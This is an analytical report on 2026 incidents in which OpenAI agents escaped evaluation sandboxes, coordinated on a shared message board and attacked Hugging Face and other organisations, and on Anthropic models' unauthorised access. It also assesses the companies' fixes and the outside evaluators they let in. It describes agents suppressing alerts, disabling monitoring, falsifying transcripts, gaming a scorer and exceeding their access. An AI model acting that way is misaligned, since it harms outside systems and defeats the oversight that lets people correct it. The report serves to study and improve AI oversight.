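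Original records can reveal what an accurate summary leaves out. An annual report could accurately state that the Safety and Security Committee "received regular updates on security incidents" even if the committee's minutes showed that its first update on the escaped agents came on 21 July, after the attack had become public. Only the minutes would show whether the committee could have prevented anything. Lawyers can also question former employees and Hugging Face's staff, who have less reason to protect OpenAI and can contradict its account. Much of the best evidence on AI companies' commitments has come from court cases, including Kolter's testimony and details of how little Anthropic could see of the military's use of Claude.

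Disclosure in court has limits too. The parties can demand only material relevant to the claims. The committee's records probably qualify, because the Foundation is a defendant and the case concerns safety oversight, but the Pentagon contract probably does not. Judges often keep trade secrets and security details under seal, and a company's legal advice normally stays confidential. The case may also settle before trial, and the public might then see only the settlement, even though the state would know far more than it does today.

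The suit could also discourage voluntary reporting. According to the Associated Press, Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may decide to investigate or publish less. This is a serious drawback, and a judge could reduce it by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for lower penalties. But exempting whatever a company discloses would let it avoid liability by publishing a report. A legal duty to report incidents would better counter the incentive to stay silent, and it would apply to every developer whether or not it expected a lawsuit.

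## What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after their agents broke into other systems

OpenAI staff noticed agents breaking their limits more than six weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Since the attack, OpenAI has paused training twice, extended its monitoring and published a long account of what went wrong. One of its research models still got onto the internet in September. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models in July and published what it changed, so readers can compare the two companies' changes.

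### Warnings in May and June

The attack began with a routine test. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

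OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that this isolation had begun to fail by 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service they all used. More agents found it and replied, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of this internet access.

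On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about unusual traffic inside the research network. Responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. On 5 July responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and closed the weaknesses they had found. On 6 July they told the software's developer. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

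OpenAI's decision to restart the same kind of evaluation without first working out why its agents were cooperating was probably the worst in the whole sequence. Responders had fixed the flaws and restored the service, as they would have done after a human intrusion, but these intruders were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time. Responders had already found it on 27 June, so someone between the on-call staff and those leaders must have failed to pass the information on.

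The on-call staff's response is partly understandable, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and alarms during such tests may be common. But the test did not include agents contacting each other or attacking the surrounding network.

OpenAI has described these events inconsistently. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". The shorter account mentions what the internal team saw in May but leaves out the June alarm and the advice to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. That is fair for 27 June at least, because someone considered whether to stop the run and advised against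 it.

### The attack and its discovery

On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

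METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt by the agents to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. The agents acted on the assumption that the program would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI had not built that check into its version, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Many of the agents were given tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks are 22 percent of the test but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

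OpenAI already ran monitors on the written reasoning from many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not from these evaluations. The reasoning in these evaluations contained plenty that monitors could have flagged. For example, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while weighing whether to continue the attack.

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

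On 19 July an alarm went off inside OpenAI over what agents were doing to the company's own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI admitted the connection soon after discovering it. But the alarm came six days after the attack had ended, and only because the agents had also targeted OpenAI's own systems. Otherwise, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack. Hugging Face's investigators already had the address of an OpenAI system in their evidence.

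Containing the models took longer than OpenAI first thought. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving this family of research models, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version that was still running. The company apparently did not have a complete list of where its most dangerous models were in use.

### The faults OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI published its main list of fixes on 26 August. The table shows the faults it acknowledged, what it promised, its progress as of that day and what has become public since.

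| Fault | Promised change | State on 26 August 2026 | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations | Monitor all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required | OpenAI's own replay of the July attack; METR and Redwood Research later reported a gap in monitoring |
| Early warnings did not reach the right people | Set rules on when to escalate, who responds, and who may stop or restart a run | Partly still in development | OpenAI stopped training after an incident in September |
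| Agents got round the isolation of the sandboxes | Add independent layers of isolation and cut internet access | Partly built | A research model reached the internet in September; OpenAI then found and fixed more gaps |
| Responders needed faster ways to stop evaluations | Build a tool that halts them across the company | In development | OpenAI reports better shutdown systems before training restarted in October |
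| Training had reinforced cheating, and agents rarely gave up | Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Under way | Astra attacked surrounding systems in none of OpenAI's trap tests |

An auditor would question the third column. OpenAI's technical report lists most of these repairs under the heading "Changes made", but the text under that heading often uses "is developing" or "will" to describe them. For example, in late August OpenAI was still writing the escalation rules, which address the fault that let the evaluations restart in July. OpenAI already had an incident response plan before the attack, so improving the written rules will not be enough by itself.

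OpenAI's strongest claim is that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI also says it used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so they ought to catch the July attack. Their score on an incident that engineers had not studied, along with their number of false alarms, would be better evidence of how well they work.

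METR also found that the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. They had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though always on a small scale. A company that relies on transcripts to monitor its agents therefore needs other records to check them against, such as logs of network traffic. OpenAI has promised more monitoring of that kind too.

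Better detection matters less than the new rule that responders pause the activity unless they can dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. In June, the alarm worked and the responders understood roughly what had caused it, so better detection would not have been enough. They knew the alarm was genuine, so the new rule would have required them to stop the run, provided the alert counted as severe under the escalation rules.

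A large group of agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. METR found that within a few hours of the first message in July, more than 50 agents had joined the new board and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI says it eventually aims for a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person.

Nobody outside OpenAI had checked its fixes by the end of August. METR's investigation did not cover the planned fixes, and METR did not see the technical report before publication. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes of an incident, a question that only OpenAI had answered for the July attack.

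### Two pauses and their conditions

Both companies stopped some work after the incidents, and they have since restarted most of it.

| What the company paused | When | What it did before restarting | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the research model behind the attack, and models derived from it | From 25 July | Reviews each use separately, under restrictions and monitoring | No general restart announced in August |
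| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Hardened and attacked its own research systems; expanded monitoring | Resumed |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and tests of behaviour and safeguards | Resumed |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Had agents try to escape; fixed what they found; restricted internet access | Resumed |
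| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Asked partners to adopt new rules on isolation and monitoring | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks up to late August | Built a program that detects and blocks escapes | Mostly resumed; some still paused on 31 August |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's agents had learned some of their bad habits during this stage of training, so pausing it made sense.

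Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued after the August pause while the largest run stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives OpenAI's condition for starting that run: "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI repeated on 26 August that the run was on hold, then restarted the work two days later.

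The condition was reasonable but set no measurable threshold, so OpenAI decided how much evidence was enough. It could have written, for example, that it would proceed once agents had tried to leave the sandbox in fewer than one in 10,000 test runs and the monitors had caught every attempt. Outsiders could then have argued about the number beforehand and asked for the result afterwards.

OpenAI says the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is hard to verify from outside but likely true, because computers bought for training lose money when they stand idle. The cost makes the pause better evidence that OpenAI was serious than a blog post would be, but it doesn't show whether the systems were safer when training resumed.

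### The September recurrence

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company says it contained the incident. It paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not learn of the restart until OpenAI announced it on 23 October, about three weeks later.

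This incident happened after the August repairs, so it is a test of them. OpenAI had promised technical controls that would keep high-risk work off the internet. On 26 August it also wrote that some research was restarting under the new controls while other work still needed upgrades. The September model may have been running under the new controls, which would mean they failed, or somewhere OpenAI had not yet upgraded, which would mean it restarted work before the controls were in place. OpenAI had warned in its technical report that agents might find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system.

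During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software OpenAI used and errors in how it had configured its services. In OpenAI's words, these weaknesses let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". The company fixed them before restarting.

OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these flaws and describing them in public. A company that did no such testing would have had fewer known flaws but weaker defences. But the results also show that the August repairs were incomplete, because a month after OpenAI described its new layers of isolation, agents that tried to get through them still could.

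OpenAI took some comfort from its monitors because its tests found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. The tests don't rule out a more difficult route that the monitors would miss, and difficulty has not been much of an obstacle for these agents.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. As worded, the assurance covers only the safeguards around OpenAI's products, and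 the July attack started in a research environment that did not use those safeguards.

### Breaches that came to light later

OpenAI has searched its records for other incidents since July, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. In August, the known victims of the July breakout were Hugging Face and four unnamed services. Most of the increase could come from searching old records more thoroughly, so it does not show that the problem grew twentyfold in the autumn. To judge the repairs, outsiders need to know when each agent acted, which is hard to infer from the date of the notice.

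In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The incident adds to the evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was poor in June, but it came before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't be used to judge whether the August repairs worked.

The notice is different because OpenAI sent it two weeks after promising to improve its response to incidents. The government waited between 10 and 40 days for it, depending on when in August staff found the access. Hugging Face, by contrast, had heard the same day OpenAI made the connection. In October, the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon admitted that the response had been "not good enough", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry*.

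Some delay is defensible, because an early notice may be wrong and a company that finds a suspicious entry in millions of old records has to establish what happened before it alarms a government. But a short first notice, such as "Our agents may have accessed your system in June, and we are still investigating", would have let Australian officials check their own logs sooner, which matters because organisations delete some logs after a few months.

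In its August plan, OpenAI promises to settle who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". That would help if the delay came from confusion over whose job it was, but the plan sets no deadline. A promise to notify an affected organisation within, say, 72 hours of finding evidence of access would be much easier to check, since both organisations would have the dates.

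### Safety cases and a model held back

OpenAI now also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. The developer must state a claim, such as "this system will not harm people outside the test", and set out the evidence and assumptions it depends on.

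It is easy to see how this could have helped on 6 July, when OpenAI was about to restart its evaluations. Someone writing a safety case would have had to defend at least these claims:

- The sandboxes will keep agents off the internet.
- If an agent gets out, a monitor will notice.
- If a monitor raises an alarm, staff will stop the run in time.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, so the author would have had some evidence for the first claim, though agents had already got past the isolation in May and June. The monitors of written reasoning weren't running on these evaluations, and nine days earlier, staff had looked at an alarm and let the run continue. A reviewer who read those answers on one page might well have refused to restart. In practice, different people knew different parts of this, and nobody was required to put them together.

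Safety cases work only if someone is prepared to reject a bad one. An author who wants to restart can write "we have patched the known vulnerabilities" and make it sound sufficient. Roughly this happened in July, without a safety case. OpenAI would also have to require safety cases early enough. The model behind the attack was still in research and was never going to reach customers, so the company's reviews before internal use and before release could miss a similar model. Requiring a safety case for each high-risk evaluation would cover such a model, but it would slow down the testing OpenAI uses to learn what its models can do.

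OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging than its pauses after the July attack and the September incident. It paused work those times because something had already gone wrong, whereas it delayed Astra, a finished or nearly finished product, because the model did not yet meet the company's standards, and it gave up sales to do so. Still, the value of the delay depends on the condition for ending it. If OpenAI releases the model later, it should be able to show which test the model had failed, what changed, and how the model did on a new version of that test.

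### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the outside organisation that set up the test environment had left it connected by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The testers had given it internet access on purpose.

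Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, Claude did not have to break out of anything in the July 30 incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which explained away evidence that the systems were real and took harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic considers its preliminary investigation unfinished. It concedes that it relied largely on a single layer of defence and that its monitoring had left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". For most of them, it had only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had the same gap, and both companies monitored their training and their coding agents more closely than the tests in which they removed the safeguards.

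The advantage of Anthropic's new detector over OpenAI's monitoring is that it blocks an action before it happens, without a half-hour window for someone to decide. If a model tries aggressively to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the detector also ends the task and alerts a person. The drawback is that false alarms will end legitimate tests, and engineers are tempted to loosen a detector that does this too often.

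Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they run it. Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's answer is to train agents to stop when a task is broken. That would also help in ordinary use, but it is harder to get right. Checking the tasks takes less work, and an auditor can verify it from the records.

Anthropic also reviewed transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none had led them to compromise an outside system. This is moderately good evidence because Anthropic was looking for failures, but it searched the transcripts with its own monitors.

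Anthropic's best-known step was a security drive that began in early April, months before it disclosed the incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, switched some researchers to safeguards, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. The drive was expensive and probably worthwhile, but it was not a response to the July incidents, and Anthropic says it overlooked the evaluations where they occurred.

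Anthropic had also intervened in training before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them as faulty. Anthropic slowed its own work in both cases before any outsider had complained, which is unusually good evidence that someone at the company could stop work.

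Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake in June. Adding monitors does not solve this problem, and may make it worse if reviewers get more warnings than they can investigate. Anthropic is tightening the rules on when a reviewer may dismiss a warning.

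To test whether faulty training environments make break-ins more likely, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models and the same model before this extra training behaved less badly in the same simulations. The experiment suggests that better training environments make break-ins less likely. It can't show how much less likely, because another AI model simulated all the tools and the systems under attack.

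Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. This matters for monitoring at every laboratory, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss more. Anthropic has added technical measures against this. OpenAI's monitors also depend on models' written reasoning, so they too could get worse without anyone changing them.

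In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case. As with Medicare, whether it counts against the August measures depends on when the model acted. If it acted in the spring, Anthropic's first search missed the case. If it acted in September, it either got past the measures or was running somewhere without them.

### What would show that a repair lasts

A pause prevents incidents mainly by reducing the number of risky runs, so two weeks without an incident during a pause don't show whether the new controls work. The controls have to work when the company is running thousands of agents again and wants to release something.

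Even then, a short quiet period shows little. Suppose that serious escapes happen once every two months on average and that the repairs changed nothing. If escapes occur independently, the chance of two months without one would still be

e^(−1) ≈ 0.37,

or more than one in three. After six quiet months it would be about 5 percent, provided that the company had run a similar amount of risky work throughout and would have noticed an escape. Two months after OpenAI's October restart, it would have been too early to draw much comfort from silence.

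The September incident proves that OpenAI's protections had not covered every route to the internet, but not that they were useless, because nobody knows how many attempts they stopped. How far an agent gets before it is caught also matters. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm that led to their discovery. If OpenAI noticed the September incident within an hour, its monitoring had improved a great deal even though its isolation had failed, but if it took a week, both had failed. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the times of the first forbidden connection, the first alarm and the shutdown, and doing so need not reveal any weakness.

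OpenAI could also measure its response without waiting for another accident. Someone could stage 50 harmless escapes over three months, at random hours and without warning the staff on duty, and record how many set off an alarm and how many the responders stopped within 30 minutes. OpenAI has promised automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, so it may soon have some of these figures. Figures for nights, weekends and the week before a launch would be especially useful.

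OpenAI will also face pressure to weaken its most expensive controls, such as its monitoring of Astra, which needs a lot of computing power. Engineers will find cheaper methods, and some may be just as good. But a manager who is short of computing power could also save some by monitoring only a sample of runs, and no outsider would notice. Each quarter, OpenAI could publish the share of tool-using runs that its monitors covered and the number of exceptions managers approved. Outsiders could then see a fall from 100 percent to 60 before an incident revealed it.

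## Outside evaluators: from pledge to access

Even if OpenAI measured how often its staff stop an escaping agent in time, outsiders would still have to trust the company's figures. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff, could check those figures against the logs. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators in, and six companies signed a White House document that also calls for outside review. Anthropic has since kept much of its promise, while OpenAI has started something useful but has not done all it promised.

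### The pledge and the Accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise on 12 September in an essay that also urged the industry to slow down. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, quotes him as writing that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

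These phrases are loose, but they rule some things out. An employee who studies a model's behaviour can ask a colleague why the team cancelled a test, search old messages about it and read the code. An evaluator who can do none of this doesn't have employee-like access. Nor does an evaluator have editorial independence if the company can strike out conclusions it dislikes.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies to much less. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The one-page document has four layers of control, including internal controls, a board committee and outside review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the outside review pledge as a commitment to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

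Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but it doesn't set a deadline, name an auditor, include a penalty or explain how to conduct the reviews. A company could arguably comply by hiring a consultancy to review one model for a week in 2029.

### Negotiating the right to publish

Letting outside testers publish freely would be a big change from past practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit their work "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication", and OpenAI's confidential information included anything an unreleased model had written. A tester who caught such a model deceiving a user could not have quoted the deception without permission. OpenAI did let several testers, including METR and Apollo Research, publish after it checked their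 drafts for confidentiality and accuracy.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, three weeks after the pledges. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not match all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was only following its standard practice of redacting confidential information and was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

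The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would leak their secrets to rivals. METR, for example, works with several competing developers. It has also disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public AI models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

One proposal in the talks was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would protect secrets without affecting the findings, but it would strain the small supply of qualified evaluators. Another was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would be much more harmful because engineers are unlikely to admit mistakes to an outsider in front of a colleague.

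### Six people inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR inside access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

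METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, though METR will find it hard to judge how well Anthropic catches misuse by real customers without seeing what those customers do. Architecture could become a safety matter as well as a commercial one if a new design let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because monitors at both companies depend on that written reasoning.

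METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is building three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
3. Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier.

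SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is also at an early stage.

Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" is true of METR but not yet of SecureBio. Anthropic says that new evaluators first need to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. This is a good reason to limit a newcomer's access, but a weaker reason to control what it may publish, since Anthropic could publish a correction if SecureBio made a mistake.

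Some security specialists doubted that the team was big enough. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs wrote, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, though those inspectors don't need the bank's invitation. Krell pointed out that banks get teams of inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

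He is right that six people can't read everything, but an auditor can learn a lot by picking a few important claims and tracing each to the original records. This works only if METR picks the claims. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, which suggests that METR can pick them.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations in the first phase. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems, checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

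In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, notes that OpenAI presented this as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects that the company is backing away from the pledge and falling back on the Accord, which is much easier to satisfy.

The best documented of the four agreements is with Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, a team of six will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

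- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One transcript of a model disabling a monitor would refute the third claim, but confirming it requires either all the records of internal use or a sample that Apollo has drawn itself. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. If Apollo found nothing in the records for two models in October, that would be little evidence about a third model in September.

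METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behaviour, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than what METR proposed in October. Limiting the assessment to one run is a serious restriction, because the attack on Hugging Face involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and METR would probably not assess a similar model today.

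Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Transluce, another research lab, gets access to models, safety documents and to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

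The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, without customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Code, datasets, training results and checkpoints relevant to the agreed claims |
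| Access to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No approval needed for findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations; special rules for what employees say |
| Redaction | Only in narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

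### How far the pilot falls short

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved co-workers.

The restriction on conversations may do more damage than the lack of Slack access. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer whose manager told her to leave a failed test out of a safety case would be a valuable witness, but she would probably keep quiet once she learned that the company would be told. Interviews are weak evidence by themselves, but evaluators often learn from them which records to ask for.

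Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the monitor's logs to publish this. The rule has some merit, because people misremember things and an evaluator should look for records anyway. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

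OpenAI answers these criticisms by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and help establish good practice. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to staff who aren't on the list.

The reply explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they give less than Altman promised. He set a standard himself by comparing the evaluators to employees. OpenAI also had an example to copy, since Anthropic's terms had been public for a month. A better defence would be that OpenAI is trying four organisations with different skills at once, and that a company whose agents recently broke into other systems should be careful about giving access to its research environment. But those reasons support a slow start with a date for the next step, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have given one.

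Seven weeks before the pilot, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need "employee-equivalent access". It pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo then accepted less access than it had called necessary, and described the pilot as an ambitious first step toward broader rights.

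This compromise is defensible because Apollo insisted on a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, a report of no subversion could mislead readers into thinking that Apollo had looked everywhere. Apollo has already said publicly that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

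By early December, none of OpenAI's four assessors appears to have published results from the pilot, and METR's embedded team at Anthropic does not appear to have published any results either. The Accord's other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, do not appear to have announced any comparable programme. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free use of models, but that is far less than hosting an embedded team. None of the four has missed a deadline, since the Accord doesn't set one.

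### What METR's earlier reviews established

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff got desks at Anthropic. The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage work or escape control. Anthropic supported its claims with capability tests, trial audits of the models' alignment, observations of deployed models and descriptions of its safeguards. METR noted that the public version of the report also included much of this evidence, so a careful outsider could have judged a good part of the argument without special access.

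Access mattered more for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials, and METR (2026) found that the evidence was "generally clearly represented". Nobody who had only the public version could have confirmed this. METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria and tried to mark every place where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so readers could tell which conclusions they could not check themselves.

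The reviewers were much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. They examined its section on the risks of automated research, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

One reason was a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used the model. METR criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic had framed them. Its own research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. If a few engineers say that a model couldn't do their jobs, for instance, it could still be speeding up the whole company considerably. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

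METR disputed Anthropic's argument, but the conclusion could still have been correct. A compliance review would miss this kind of fault, because Anthropic had published the report its policy required. Finding it takes someone competent to judge the reasoning.

METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report in response to the criticism and prepared an updated review to match. It published both reviews and recommended the original, because that one judged the report as Anthropic had first written it. This is good practice, because readers who see only a review of the revised report can't learn how well the company reasoned before outsiders criticized it. Outside review changed the report in this case, but the episode doesn't show whether it changed any decision about a model.

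METR has also tested whether internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI catches what it should. This is closer to an auditor's test of whether a control works in practice.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

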